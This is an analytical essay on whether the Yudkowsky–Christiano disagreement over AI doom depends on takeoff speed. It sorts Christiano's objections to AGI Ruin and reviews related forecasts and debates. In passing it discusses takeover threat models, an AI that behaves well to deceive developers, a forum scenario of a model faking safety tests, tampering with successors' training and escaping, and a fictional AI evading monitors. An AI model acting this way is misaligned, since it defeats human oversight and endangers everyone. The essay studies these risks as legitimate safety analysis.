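An intelligence explosion could happen in any of these worlds, and it could make gradual gains sharp in practice. If AI research went 50 times as fast, a year's worth of small improvements would take about a week, and people couldn't study each new system before the next one replaced it. But if AI systems were equally good at alignment research, that work might speed up by the same amount. People who agree on how fast the explosion would be can still disagree about whether AI systems would be that good at alignment research.

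### What recent progress shows

AI's abilities have lately risen much faster than its measured effect on economic output. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) measured how often AI agents completed real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent did so on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

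That is a 16-fold rise in 13 months, but it needn't reflect a jump in underlying ability. Steady improvement can look sudden because a project that is nearly good enough counts as a failure. If each project had ten parts and an agent had to get all of them right, raising its reliability on each part from 69% to 92% would produce the whole rise. Two other leading models scored about 21% in the same table, so some systems fall in between.

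The effect on finished products is much smaller. A study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match. Most of the gain is lost between writing code and releasing a product, though better models may remove some of the bottlenecks. The comparison with the freelance projects is loose because the two studies cover different work and different models.

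Some economists expect the lag to last. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, say that an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, yet they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline, at which output takes 14 to 18 years to double. If they are right, Christiano's test won't classify takeoff as slow or fast during that period, because output won't double within four years.

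There is better evidence for the beginnings of an intelligence explosion. The independent evaluator METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It also estimated that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check these estimates.

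By the rough formula above, automating about half of research would double its pace. Half is well short of the steep part of the curve, and one doubling doesn't establish that progress will keep accelerating, but it does make an explosion harder to dismiss as speculation. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that METR's report has led many people to reconsider when they expect powerful AI.

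METR's estimate doesn't show whether capability gains are sharp. Developers can train models most easily on well-specified tasks, so faster progress on them could come from general methods or from a lot of targeted training. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes much faster progress on large software tasks that need few new ideas and have easily checked results. Its author nearly doubled the probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, but only to a little under 30%. This uneven progress fits the gradual view better, though models have also improved at many other things from one generation to the next.

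The absence of a sharp gain so far also does not refute people who expect one. Suppose that in 2022 one person expected a jump at a random time in the next ten years, and another expected no jump. An observer who initially gave each view a 50% chance of being right would, after four years without a jump, give the first view about 38%. If the first person expected the jump only once AI could do research without human help, the same four years would be hardly any evidence against that view.

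### The olympiad bet and Christiano's changed forecast

Yudkowsky and Christiano had difficulty finding a prediction that would separate their views before it was too late to matter. Christiano offered a 25% chance that the economy would grow by more than 10% a year for four consecutive years before 2045, but Yudkowsky could win such a bet early only when the end of the world was visibly close.

They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for secondary-school students. Christiano recorded the terms in early 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave less than an 8% chance that an AI would win a gold medal in any year from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Yudkowsky won the bet in July 2025, when systems from OpenAI and Google reached the gold-medal standard. A prediction market resolved to yes, and a commenter on Christiano's post says Christiano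 confirmed the result.

Yudkowsky's win was small. He also thought a gold medal unlikely, and by Christiano's scoring he earned one bit of credit, which would double his weight relative to Christiano's in an average of their forecasts. Christiano had written that a loss might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that engineering effort matters more than the steady scaling of models. He had also said that he would update less if an AI won gold in only some of the years and couldn't solve the hardest problems. That is what happened, since the 2025 systems solved five of the six problems and failed the last. He also thought the bet had little to do with whether progress is continuous in fields with heavy investment, because few people had been investing in theorem proving.

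His forecast has since moved further. In a 2026 forum discussion of *AGI Ruin*, a commenter who had spoken to Christiano a few days earlier reported that he now gave only a 40% chance to a slow takeoff by his own definition. If the report is accurate, the leading gradualist now thinks his best-known prediction will probably fail. The commenter didn't say why Christiano changed his mind. Because the prediction is about world output, he could now expect AI to advance faster or the economy to respond more slowly, without having come any closer to Yudkowsky on sharpness.

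There seems to be no published estimate showing whether his estimate of overall risk changed along with this forecast. His recent figures sound much more alarming than the 22% he gave for an AI takeover in 2023, but they aren't estimates of the same thing. In *Paul Christiano* (2026), a November 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he put the risk of an AI takeover within the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises him as giving a 50% chance of disaster if developers go as fast as they can, and EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) gives the period as three years.

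The 50% applies only if the companies take no proactive steps. Christiano could consistently still put the overall risk at 22% if he thought there was at most a 44% chance that they would take none. It seems more likely that his overall estimate has risen, but a changed view of economic takeoff could explain only part of a large rise. Even if all of his 22% came from fast takeoffs, increasing the chance of a fast takeoff from a third to 60% would raise the overall risk only to 40%.

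The reasons he gave Patel also don't depend on world output doubling in four years before it doubles in a single year. He stressed how soon superintelligence might arrive, how likely people are to lose control of it during a rapid intelligence explosion, and how poorly AI companies protect their systems from theft, which would put them at a disadvantage if they slowed down.

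## The 2022 lists by Yudkowsky and Christiano, sorted by dependence on takeoff

Christiano gave his fullest account of where he differs from Yudkowsky in his June 2022 reply to *AGI Ruin*. If takeoff explains most of their dispute, most of his objections should no longer persuade a reader who adopts Yudkowsky's view of takeoff but changes no other belief. Going through the objections one at a time gives a rough test of this.

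### What the two documents contain

*AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* has 43 numbered points, which Yudkowsky calls a poorly organised list of individual rants. In points 1 to 9, he argues that humanity can't avoid the problem, because AI won't stop at human level, a powerful enough system could overpower everyone, and a developer who builds only weak systems doesn't stop somebody else from building a strong one a few months later. In points 10 to 36, he argues that existing methods won't solve it. He says developers can only train a system in conditions where its mistakes don't kill them, yet it must still behave well once it can kill them. He also says training shapes a system's behaviour without giving anyone control over its goals, and nobody can read its internal workings well enough to check them. In points 37 to 43, he says that the field of AI safety is mostly unproductive and that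 nobody has a plan.

Few of Yudkowsky's points are about speed. In point 1, he warns that events may happen too fast for people to react, and in point 15, he says that fast capability gains are likely and may break many safeguards at once. Most of the others are about knowledge that people lack. He thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing the simple ideas that really work.

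Christiano's reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, lists 19 agreements and then 27 disagreements, which he says he mostly states without argument. Some of the disagreements are predictions about AI. Others criticise how Yudkowsky reasons, and the last is about whether *AGI Ruin* was important to write.

### The sorting rule and the result

An item depends on takeoff if someone who holds Christiano's position on it, for his reasons, would abandon that position once convinced of Yudkowsky's view of takeoff. This assumes that their other beliefs change only if the change follows from that view. The item depends partly on takeoff if they would lose an important reason for the position but keep another, and it doesn't depend on takeoff if their reasons for the position would be mostly unaffected.

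The sorting is this report's own, and Christiano might dispute parts of it. He didn't number his items, so the numbers below follow the order he listed them in. "Explosion" is short for an intelligence explosion, and "sharp gains" for sharp capability generalisation.

| No. | Christiano's position | Depends on takeoff? | Sense of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Researchers can learn a lot about alignment by trial and error before the first critical try | Partly | Sharp gains |
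| 2 | Other powerful AI will exist before any AI can suddenly overpower humanity with nanotechnology | Yes | Sharp gains or explosion |
| 3 | Training weeds out AI that hides its abilities, so milder versions of dangerous abilities will show first | Partly | Sharp gains |
| 4 | AI will get better at improving itself gradually, with no crucial threshold | Yes | Explosion |
| 5 | Aligned AI can reduce the danger without a single decisive act | Yes | Sharp gains or explosion |
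| 6 | Ordinary policy influence is a better bet than a developer seizing overwhelming power | Partly | Any |
| 7 | AI will greatly help alignment research before it is catastrophically dangerous | Yes | Sharp gains or explosion |
| 8 | Yudkowsky reasons too loosely about how AI behaves outside its training | No | |
| 9 | Developers can keep training AI as it gradually improves, so it need not cope with one drastic change | Yes | Sharp gains |
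| 10 | Yudkowsky is probably wrong to expect sharp capability gains | Yes | Sharp gains |
| 11 | MIRI's failures are weak evidence of how hard alignment is | No | |
| 12 | Yudkowsky misjudges how scientific research works | No | |
| 13 | The failure of one version of an idea doesn't doom research on it | No | |
| 14 | Yudkowsky is unreasonably pessimistic about understanding AI's internal workings | No | |
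| 15 | Early powerful AI will combine skills it learned on small tasks with quick feedback | Partly | Sharp gains |
| 16 | Researchers can study problems such as deception in advance | Partly | Sharp gains |
| 17 | *AGI Ruin* doesn't engage with the most serious hopes for alignment | No | |
| 18 | Natural selection is a weak analogy for AI training | No | |
| 19 | Checking AI's work is much easier than producing it | No | |
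| 20 | Training AI to imitate human thought may be good enough to compete | No | |
| 21 | Alignment could succeed in any of several ways | No | |
| 22 | AI may transform the world before it understands much that people don't | Partly | Sharp gains |
| 23 | AI systems won't at first cooperate by reading each other's code | Partly | Explosion |
| 24 | Training can make AI systems expose each other's faults, whatever their incentives | No | |
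| 25 | AI could be superhuman at research before it is superhuman at manipulating people | Partly | Sharp gains |
| 26 | Surviving worlds needn't have the kind of plan Yudkowsky is looking for | Partly | Sharp gains or explosion |
| 27 | Not having written *AGI Ruin* doesn't show that other people can't contribute | No | |

Six of the disagreements depend on takeoff, nine partly depend on it, and 12 don't. Of the 15 that depend on it at least partly, sharp gains matter for 13, an intelligence explosion for seven, and economic takeoff speed for only one. That one is the item about policy, because a visible economic upheaval would give governments more warning. Christiano's test based on world output is therefore a poor guide to which of his objections would survive.

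### Disagreements that depend on takeoff

Some of the six are claims about takeoff. Christiano expects AI to improve AI by doing research much as people do, and to get a little better at it each year. He reads Yudkowsky as expecting extremely fast self-improvement before AI is superhuman at anything else, including alignment research.

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who reviewed Christiano's list in December 2023, proposes a way for smooth progress to still speed up abruptly. Kosoy suggests replacing Christiano's single hyperbola with two, one for AI that helps researchers in mundane ways and one for AI designed specifically to improve itself. The second starts lower but climbs more steeply. Progress follows whichever is higher, so it could speed up abruptly when the second overtakes the first.

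For example, let the ordinary curve be 1/(10 − t) and the self-improvement curve be 1/(4(4 − t)), with t in years. They meet at year 2, when both equal 1/8. Progress then becomes four times as fast, though its level doesn't jump, and the time left until it becomes infinite falls from eight years to two. A forecaster who had followed the ordinary curve perfectly until then would have had no warning of the change.

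The item about continued training answers one of Yudkowsky's central arguments, that good behaviour has to carry over from safe conditions to very different and dangerous ones. Christiano replies that no foreseeable way of building AI requires one big transfer. Developers can keep training the system as its intelligence gradually rises, so each new situation differs only a little from the last. This reply depends on gradual improvement, because if a model became far more capable within one training run, developers would face the big transfer that Yudkowsky describes.

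A *pivotal act* is Yudkowsky's term for one large action that prevents anybody else from building an AI that destroys the world. His usual example is an AI that burns all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He doesn't recommend this, but thinks it only mildly overstates how powerful the AI would have to be. Christiano thinks the notion is misguided, because aligned AI could reduce the danger gradually. It could advance alignment research, demonstrate the risk convincingly, and use up the resources and opportunities that a hostile AI would need to grow explosively. These take time, and they require aligned AI to be common before dangerous AI appears. Someone who expected one system to get far ahead of all others would have to care a lot about what that system did first.

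The item about AI's help with alignment research is harder to place. Christiano expects AI to generate ideas, notice problems with them and suggest fixes well before it can double the pace of AI research. He thinks that by the time it can double that pace, it can also greatly accelerate alignment research. A fast explosion wouldn't by itself refute him, since the same AI would be speeding up both. But he would have to give up this position if he accepted the rest of Yudkowsky's picture, in which AI becomes dangerous before it is much use for alignment research.

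The hope that AI will help with alignment research depends on a slow takeoff, but a slow takeoff may not be enough. Kosoy objects that the goals of AI research are much easier to specify than those of alignment research, so developers can train AI to be good at AI research sooner. If she is right, AI could improve gradually for ten years and still help mainly with AI research rather than alignment.

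### Disagreements that depend on it partly

The disagreement about trial and error depends partly on takeoff speed. Kosoy treats it as a consequence of takeoff speed, because a slow takeoff gives researchers years with systems much like the dangerous ones. There is a good case for that, since a sharp gain would deprive them of the most relevant practice, on systems just short of dangerous. But they could still learn from the evidence Christiano mentions, which was already available in 2022. It includes toy models of alignment failures, standards for understanding AI systems that no method could yet meet, and unanswered theoretical questions.

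Yudkowsky might not change his mind about this item even if he changed it about takeoff. He told Kosoy that solving the problem would still be impossibly hard even with some practice on weak, safe systems, and that humanity should stop and make people more intelligent before continuing. So an item can depend on takeoff for someone on Christiano's side but not for someone on Yudkowsky's.

Christiano's argument about studying problems in advance also depends partly on takeoff speed. In point 13, Yudkowsky considers an AI that behaves well to deceive its developers. If this problem comes about midway in the order in which alignment problems naturally appear, about half of them will first appear after AI has begun to deceive people. Christiano replies that researchers can study deception early. If they fail to solve it, they die whatever the other problems are, and if they solve it, they can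 go on to study the rest. This logic holds at any speed, but researchers also need time to study the rest, and after a sharp gain in capability the remaining problems might all arrive together.

Christiano's position on planning is also weaker if takeoff is fast. He doesn't think that surviving worlds have the kind of plan Yudkowsky wants, and he doubts that Yudkowsky has a clear idea of what successful plans look like. Yet he agrees, in one of his 19 points of agreement, that if the problem is severe and emerges quickly, it would be better to have a clearer plan well in advance. Someone who became convinced that it would emerge quickly should move somewhat towards Yudkowsky's view on planning, though they could still think he is a poor judge of plans.

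Yudkowsky seems to expect that an AI able to perform a pivotal act could also manipulate people very well, so having two such systems debate before a human judge would be pointless. Christiano thinks superhuman research could well come before superhuman manipulation, because developers will train AI mainly for research, give it research tools and have many copies collaborate, whereas one system trying to win a debate has none of this help. A sharp gain across many fields at once would make the order matter much less, because both abilities might arrive within weeks of each other, though the advantages of tools and collaboration would remain.

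### Disagreements that don't depend on it

*Interpretability* researchers try to work out what is happening inside an AI system by studying its computations. Yudkowsky says that nobody knows whether such a system is planning to kill us. He argues that even if researchers caught a moderately powerful system planning this, they still wouldn't know how to build a stronger one that wasn't. And if they trained a system to stop having the thoughts that a detector flags, he says, they would partly be training it to have bad thoughts that the detector misses.

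Christiano agrees that the problem is hard and that many people are too optimistic. He objects to Yudkowsky's high confidence, which he attributes to general intuitions and little knowledge of the field. He claims that nobody can yet be confident about how much understanding is achievable or what it could be used for. This item arguably depends partly on takeoff, because a sharp gain might replace the thoughts that researchers had learned to read with unfamiliar ones. Someone who expects a sharp gain therefore has one more reason for pessimism, but that expectation doesn't show what interpretability can achieve.

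Whether people can check AI's work is another separate question. Yudkowsky argues that no output is both powerful enough to save the world and simple enough for humans to check. He compares this to showing an air conditioner's design to someone in the thirteenth century, who could examine every part and still not see why the air comes out cold. Christiano answers that verifying a solution is much easier than finding one in almost every field of research and development.

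Kosoy agrees with Christiano that verification is easier, but she doubts that it can be done by breaking a long argument into small pieces and having a person check each one, except in cases like a formal proof, where the rules are fixed. An informal argument may require the reader to build up a new way of thinking as they go, and nobody can do that from a fragment. If she is right, checking could fail on a complicated alignment proposal even if AI took decades to improve.

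The disagreement about evolution mainly influences views on takeoff, rather than the reverse. Accepting Yudkowsky's comparison between natural selection and AI training gives someone a reason to expect sharp gains, but a person can expect sharp gains for other reasons without accepting the comparison. Christiano prefers animal breeding as an analogy, because breeders choose the traits they want. He guesses that people bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would probably keep those traits across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly people ran the programme carefully, he thinks it might fail only at a level far beyond current human abilities. Kosoy replies that people might learn to game whatever the breeders measured. Breeders would also have an easier job than AI developers, because friendly humans already exist.

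Many of the other items in this group are about confidence. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky raises good considerations but then asserts conclusions much stronger than his arguments support. For instance, Christiano says MIRI's failure to find a formula for an AI that lets people correct it is not much evidence that no such AI is possible, because society has spent very little effort on the problem. He also says that if Yudkowsky's intuitions really rest on long experience, they should help him make better predictions than other people. Christiano recalls two predictions that went badly. Yudkowsky expected physicists to be wrong about the Higgs boson, and he thought real AI would probably come from a small group rather than a large industry.

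Kosoy grants much of this but thinks Christiano has missed a reason why ignorance should make people more worried. If engineers overlook something important about a rocket, it is much more likely to explode than to become more efficient, and a good future is a similarly narrow target. That seems right, and it is a strong reply to anyone who finds uncertainty comforting. But it doesn't justify 99.5% unless a person also thinks that almost any mistake would be fatal.

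Christiano's claim that alignment could succeed in several ways is an argument against that last step. Suppose there are five hopes for alignment, each with a 10% chance of working, and any one of them would be enough. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If they all depend on the same doubtful assumption, it could be as low as 10%. Even without considering takeoff, two people who agree that each hope is slim could be 31 points apart because they disagree about how far the hopes depend on one another.

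### What the agreements rule out

The 19 agreements are useful because a belief that two people hold with the same confidence can't explain why their estimates differ. By the same rule, two of the 19 depend on takeoff, three partly depend on it, and 14 don't.

The two agreements that depend on takeoff both describe rapid change. Christiano expects AI to transform the world within years or even months of its first large impact. He also sees no strong technological obstacle around human level, and thinks AI's share of intellectual work could easily rise from a tiny minority to a large majority within a few years. Three other agreements partly depend on takeoff: that AI might take over in an abrupt coup, that there may be no strong consensus about the danger before it is real, and that existing alignment plans will need a lot of revision. A slower takeoff would leave more time to resist a takeover,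 persuade people of the danger and revise the plans.

The other 14 rule out several common explanations of the gap. Christiano does not think people could keep control of a world containing very powerful misaligned AI, or that they could easily agree not to build it. He doesn't expect AI to adopt good goals simply because developers reward good behaviour. He says many different motives would lead a capable AI to perform well in training, since doing so protects its influence over the world. He also agrees that AI learns an accurate picture of its environment more robustly than it learns to be nice, which is close to the claim about goals in the argument for sharp capability generalisation. He disagrees with that argument mostly about how sudden the change would be and what developers could do in response.

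Christiano says that AI has "a good chance" of disempowering humanity. Yudkowsky would say the same, but he would mean something near certainty. Their agreements make ignorance of the basic arguments an unlikely explanation for this gap, but they could still assign different probabilities to nearly every step.

### How other researchers divided the same points

Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind, collected the views of eight members of its alignment team on all 43 of Yudkowsky's points. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, posted in August 2022, lists nine points with the most agreement, four with the most disagreement and 16 that divided the team most. The remaining 14 fall in between.

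The team mostly agreed that human-level ability is nothing special, that a misaligned superintelligence could easily take over, that some problems will appear only once AI is dangerous, and that training a system towards a goal doesn't make it adopt that goal. They mostly rejected the claims that the world needs a pivotal act, that alignment researchers confuse two incompatible approaches, that nobody can teach others to notice deadly problems for themselves, and that in a world that survives, people would already have a plan.

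Yudkowsky's point about fast capability gains was among the 16 that divided them. One person agreed and expected AI development and the world to become very strange very quickly after AI reached roughly human level. Another mostly agreed but added that fast gains needn't be discontinuous, and a third doubted that fast gains were likely. They also disagreed about whether the world could cooperate to avoid building advanced AI, whether AI's concepts would be alien to people, and whether humans could check any plan powerful enough to matter.

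The team drew seven cruxes from the points that divided them. One, whether capabilities will increase smoothly, is plainly about takeoff. A second comes close to it, since it asks whether AI will be useful for alignment and cooperation before or after it can deceive people well. The remaining five concern:

- how powerful a system or plan must be to save the world;
- whether global cooperation would require powerful new technology;
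- whether developers will know how capable their models are;
- how hard it will be to avoid building AI that single-mindedly pursues outcomes;
- how much more aligned AI will cost than the alternative.

The team's comments on pivotal acts also give some reason to doubt the sorting above. Several respondents disliked the idea for political reasons. They thought humans could cooperate to end the period of danger, perhaps with help from limited AI, and one thought most of the world would oppose building the most dangerous systems. Someone with those reasons could expect a sharp gain and still reject pivotal acts. Christiano's item stays among those that depend on takeoff because the alternatives he lists all need time. If it moved, the counts would be 5, 10 and 12.

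Two problems make it hard to use the team's opinions to measure the role of takeoff. First, respondents often agreed with a statement but thought it mattered little for the risk, and the survey collected only one rating to cover both judgments. Second, *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* orders each row of answers from agreement to disagreement, so readers can't follow one person across rows to see whether those who expected smooth progress were also less worried. Krakovna later wrote that she would like to see separate ratings for the statement and its implications, and that no other group seemed to have repeated the exercise.

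A mathematics graduate student who was moving into alignment research made a less formal comparison. The student had privately listed disagreements with *AGI Ruin* before seeing Christiano's reply, and found 11 points in common. Matched to the 27 items above, two of the 11 depend on takeoff (pivotal acts and Yudkowsky's confidence about fast takeoff), two partly depend on it (trial and error, and studying deception early), and seven don't, including interpretability, imitation of human thought and the complaint that Yudkowsky treats a hard problem as an impossible one. This is only one person, who already leaned Christiano's way, but it suggests that the large share of objections unrelated to takeoff isn't just due to how Christiano wrote his list.

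Kosoy also sorts Christiano's disagreements, by what generates them. She finds three sources: takeoff speed, attitudes to *prosaic alignment* (aligning AI built with roughly today's methods, mainly by experiment), and views on what kinds of argument and how much confidence are reasonable. She connects eight items with takeoff, nine with prosaic alignment and 11 with standards of argument. Five items appear under two headings, and four appear under none.

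Kosoy's eight takeoff items include all six that the table counts as dependent on takeoff. The other two are trial and error and the item about policy, which the table counts as partly dependent. So two people using different questions chose nearly the same core items. They differ more on items such as deception and manipulation, which the table counts as partly dependent on takeoff but Kosoy doesn't connect with it.

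Kosoy's own view of takeoff doesn't determine how pessimistic she is. She thinks a fairly fast takeoff is plausible, partly because she believes that today's AI lacks several key properties of human thought and that finding them will bring spurts of progress. But the same belief makes her expect transformative AI later than either Yudkowsky or Christiano does. This later date and her hopes for her own research programme make her more optimistic than Yudkowsky.

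### The 2026 reappraisal

In April 2026 a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, who isn't an alignment researcher, reread *AGI Ruin* alongside Christiano's reply. The contributor still agreed with most of Yudkowsky's points but concluded that four years of AI progress had matched Christiano's predictions better than Yudkowsky's.

Christiano's best prediction was probably about small tasks. In 2022 Yudkowsky argued that no developer could train an AI on safe, cheap exercises and then rely on it for something like building nanotechnology. Christiano expected early powerful systems to learn smaller tasks with quick feedback and then combine those skills in large projects, at first with many people involved. According to the reappraisal, this describes AI in 2026 well. Companies train models on huge numbers of short exercises, and researchers get results by working closely with them.

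The contributor also thinks Yudkowsky was wrong, in the way that matters, to say that an AI that learns to solve the problems we want solved will readily solve problems we don't want solved. Companies spend billions of dollars on exercises for particular skills, and models improve at those skills much faster than at everything else. Sharp capability gains also hadn't arrived, even though companies were already using AI heavily in AI research. Models had become better than the contributor at finding security flaws, but the contributor could still follow almost everything they did if they explained it, which is modest evidence for Christiano's view of checking.

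According to the reappraisal, though, Christiano misread Yudkowsky on studying problems in advance, because *AGI Ruin* already allows that researchers could deliberately produce some problems early. Yudkowsky doubted whether they would foresee all the right ones and whether the solutions would carry over.

Several people replied that the behavior of present models doesn't test claims about far stronger ones. One described a series of models that all look harmless and pass their safety tests, until the next is just capable enough to fake the tests, tamper with the training of its successors and escape. That model needn't improve on the previous one by an unusually large amount. Another said the lack of a sharp turn so far was unsurprising, because people still had to guide the research and models still repeated themselves without making progress when left to work alone.

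Others disputed how narrow the recent gains are. One commenter argued that models that become good software engineers also become good lawyers, and that companies can't push one skill far ahead of the rest. The same commenter thought models were still poor at the conceptual work that alignment needs, and pointed out that software engineering and AI research are among the skills a cautious person would least want AI to have. Another replied that published results from automated safety research were already stronger than those from automated capabilities research. This argument matters for Christiano's hope that AI will help with alignment before it is dangerous, and it is less about takeoff speed than about which skills AI gains first.

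Yudkowsky's general defence is that a person can know where a rocket will land without being able to predict its path. The contributor answers that some people who disagree with Yudkowsky about the landing have predicted the path well, which is a reason to think they understand rockets better. A commenter thought this too generous to Christiano, who had lost the olympiad bet and become less confident of a slow takeoff.

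Christiano's record is a good reason to trust his account of how developers train and use AI, and it supports his complaint that Yudkowsky is overconfident. But it is a much weaker reason to expect a system that can deceive its developers to behave like one that can't.

### Why the counts don't measure the gap

Between six and 15 of the 27 items on Christiano's list depend on takeoff (22% to 56%), but these percentages don't measure how much of the dispute depends on it. Christiano calls the list rambling and not exhaustive, and he could easily have split or combined items. His items on self-improvement, continued training and sharp gains overlap so much that the table may be counting one belief several times. At least five of the 12 items that don't depend on takeoff are about Yudkowsky's habits as a thinker or the merits of *AGI Ruin*, and a pessimist could concede all five and barely change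 their estimate of the risk.

A single item can also matter a great deal. The first critical try, which Yudkowsky considers the source of most of the danger, is only one of his 43 points. Suppose a reader puts the risk at 20%. Giving up all six items that depend on takeoff might raise their estimate to 35%, while no longer believing that people can check AI's work might raise it to 60%. For another reader, the two figures could be reversed. Both readers could agree with every line of *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, because Christiano doesn't say how much giving up any one item would change his own estimate.

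## Whether the pessimist case needs a fast takeoff

Many of Christiano's objections would stand even if he came to expect a fast takeoff. In *More Was Possible*, her September 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in Asterisk magazine, Clara Collier reports that Yudkowsky told her his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff, though she disagrees. If Yudkowsky is right, persuading him that AI will advance slowly would do little to close the gap between him and Christiano.

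### The argument from the first critical try

Yudkowsky and his co-author Soares explain the core of their case in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the book's online supplement. Their argument comes down to four premises:

1. Some AI, or group of AIs, will be the first that could take over the world if it tried.
2. If that AI is misaligned, it will take over, and nobody will be able to undo the failure.
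3. Experience with weaker systems isn't experience with that one, because weaker systems have no realistic chance of taking over.
4. What developers learn from weaker systems won't be enough to align it.

If all four are true, the first AI able to take over will probably do so. None of the four is about how fast AI advances or whether its abilities jump.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate why experience with weaker systems falls short by imagining that a co-worker called Bob is made dictator of a country after a trial as mock dictator of a town. The trial is a poor test because the townspeople can still beat Bob up and he has no army to send against parliament. Developers could try to fool an AI into thinking it had a chance to seize power, but an AI that falls for the trick is different from the one that will see a real chance. A long record of success wouldn't settle the matter either. Newtonian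 mechanics made superb predictions, and the only signs that it would fail near the speed of light were small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit.

These examples are good evidence that the two situations differ, however slowly AI gets from one to the other, but they don't show how much the difference matters. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), notes that anyone who sips from a new bottle of water is making a critical try, since they couldn't learn from their mistake if the water were poisoned. People don't worry about this because poison is so unlikely. People also sometimes get difficult things right the first time by practising in safer conditions that are similar enough to the real ones, as they did for the moon landing. The claim that they can't do this with AI is separate from the claim that they have only one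 chance.

The pessimist case depends mostly on the premise that lessons from weaker systems won't be enough. Speed and sharpness matter mainly as reasons to believe it. A sharp gain in capability would make the weaker systems less like the dangerous one, and a rapid intelligence explosion would leave less time to practise on them.

Takeoff speed can also affect whether any AI will be able to take over. Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no single system ever can, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to stop it. That is much harder if one system can quickly get far ahead. But he thinks it will be hard to keep a group of AIs from being able to take over by coordinating, because people will probably need some powerful AIs to restrain others, for example to defend against AI hackers. A slow takeoff may therefore change which AIs face the critical try without preventing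 the try itself.

Carlsmith also considers AIs that each seek power without coordinating. People might be unable to recover if all of them did so within days, but if the attempts came months apart, people could deal with one before the next began.

### Collier and Harms

Collier's review focuses on the book's claim that humanity gets only one shot at the real test. She thinks this depends on an unstated belief that today's AIs are too different from a superintelligence to teach us anything about it. She argues that people will have more than one shot if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast. She adds that Yudkowsky once expected AI to spend almost no time between the intelligence of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but that it has spent plenty of time there. Yet the book mentions fast takeoff in only two sentences of its introduction and does not defend the idea.

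Max Harms, who works at MIRI, replied on the forum LessWrong that the book's argument doesn't depend on "FOOM", the community's slang for an intelligence explosion. In the book's fictional takeover, an AI called Sable can't improve itself much until people have already lost control. Harms says the authors wrote it this way to show that their case doesn't need an explosion.

Harms is right about the explosion, but the argument may still need a sharp gain in ability. In the story, Sable's developers leave it to think for 16 hours overnight, and it works out a new way of thinking that their monitoring tools can't follow. Collier thinks this looks like a radical jump. One commenter disagreed, because earlier models in the story had already thought about how to avoid retraining, and because real models have also gained several major techniques in a single generation. Another conceded that a sudden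 jump breaks the monitoring in the story, but thought that a change could make an AI's reasoning unreadable to monitors without making the AI more capable. The story is weak evidence for either side, since including a jump doesn't show that the argument needs one.

Harms also thinks Collier misdescribes Yudkowsky's view of present research, which is that it is insufficient, not irrelevant. If the problem is hard enough, developers could still be far from solving it after a decade of smooth progress. Harms compares the situation to a killer asteroid detected so late that there is time for only one attempt to deflect it. Engineers have already built spacecraft and learned a lot that would help, but they still get only one attempt, because failure would kill everyone. That would be true even if the asteroid were similar to things they had dealt with before.

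The asteroid comparison answers the objection that having one shot must mean having no relevant experience. It also shows that having one shot says little about the odds of success, since the chance of deflecting the asteroid might be 5% or 95%, depending on how good the spacecraft are and how closely earlier missions resembled this one. AI is harder in one respect, because an AI, unlike an asteroid, may behave differently when it has a chance of winning. But "insufficient" could describe a risk of 30% or 99%, and Harms's correction doesn't help to choose between them.

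He accepts that a long period with weaker AI would help. But he denies that it would give people more than one try at aligning a superintelligence, since they would be learning from failures at related and probably easier tasks. That is fair, though it makes the dispute partly about wording. Collier cares about whether people can learn enough before the critical try, which they could do even if there is only one.

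In her reply, Collier withdrew the word "FOOM" as too extreme, but she still thinks the book's scenario requires a radical discontinuity between the first dangerous AI and the systems before it. Her main objection is to the book's certainty. She would agree that building superintelligence carries an unacceptably high chance of killing everyone, but Yudkowsky and Soares try to show that nothing anyone now plans to do can work. She finds their case perhaps plausible without a discontinuity, but not certain.

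Harms largely conceded this, agreeing that the book doesn't establish that everyone will certainly die. He said he would be skeptical of anyone who reached Yudkowsky's level of confidence just by reading it. He thought it might be easy to predict what a misaligned superintelligence would do, but not what people will know about alignment by the time somebody builds one. Another participant thought even that was fairly predictable, because AI's abilities are advancing faster than alignment research.

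Collier is right that the book's confidence needs more support, but that support doesn't have to come from a jump. Someone who expects entirely smooth progress could still be almost certain of catastrophe if they think alignment is too hard to solve with any realistic amount of practice. Even a very large jump wouldn't make catastrophe certain by itself, because developers might have found a method that happens to work on far more capable systems.

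### How danger can jump when ability doesn't

Yudkowsky's reply to gradualists is that the important change is in what happens after a failure. He made it in a comment on *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), by Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI. Before the change, people can observe their failures and learn from them, but after it, failure kills the observer. Yudkowsky wrote that even if the transition is smooth, an alignment method still has to work both before and after it.

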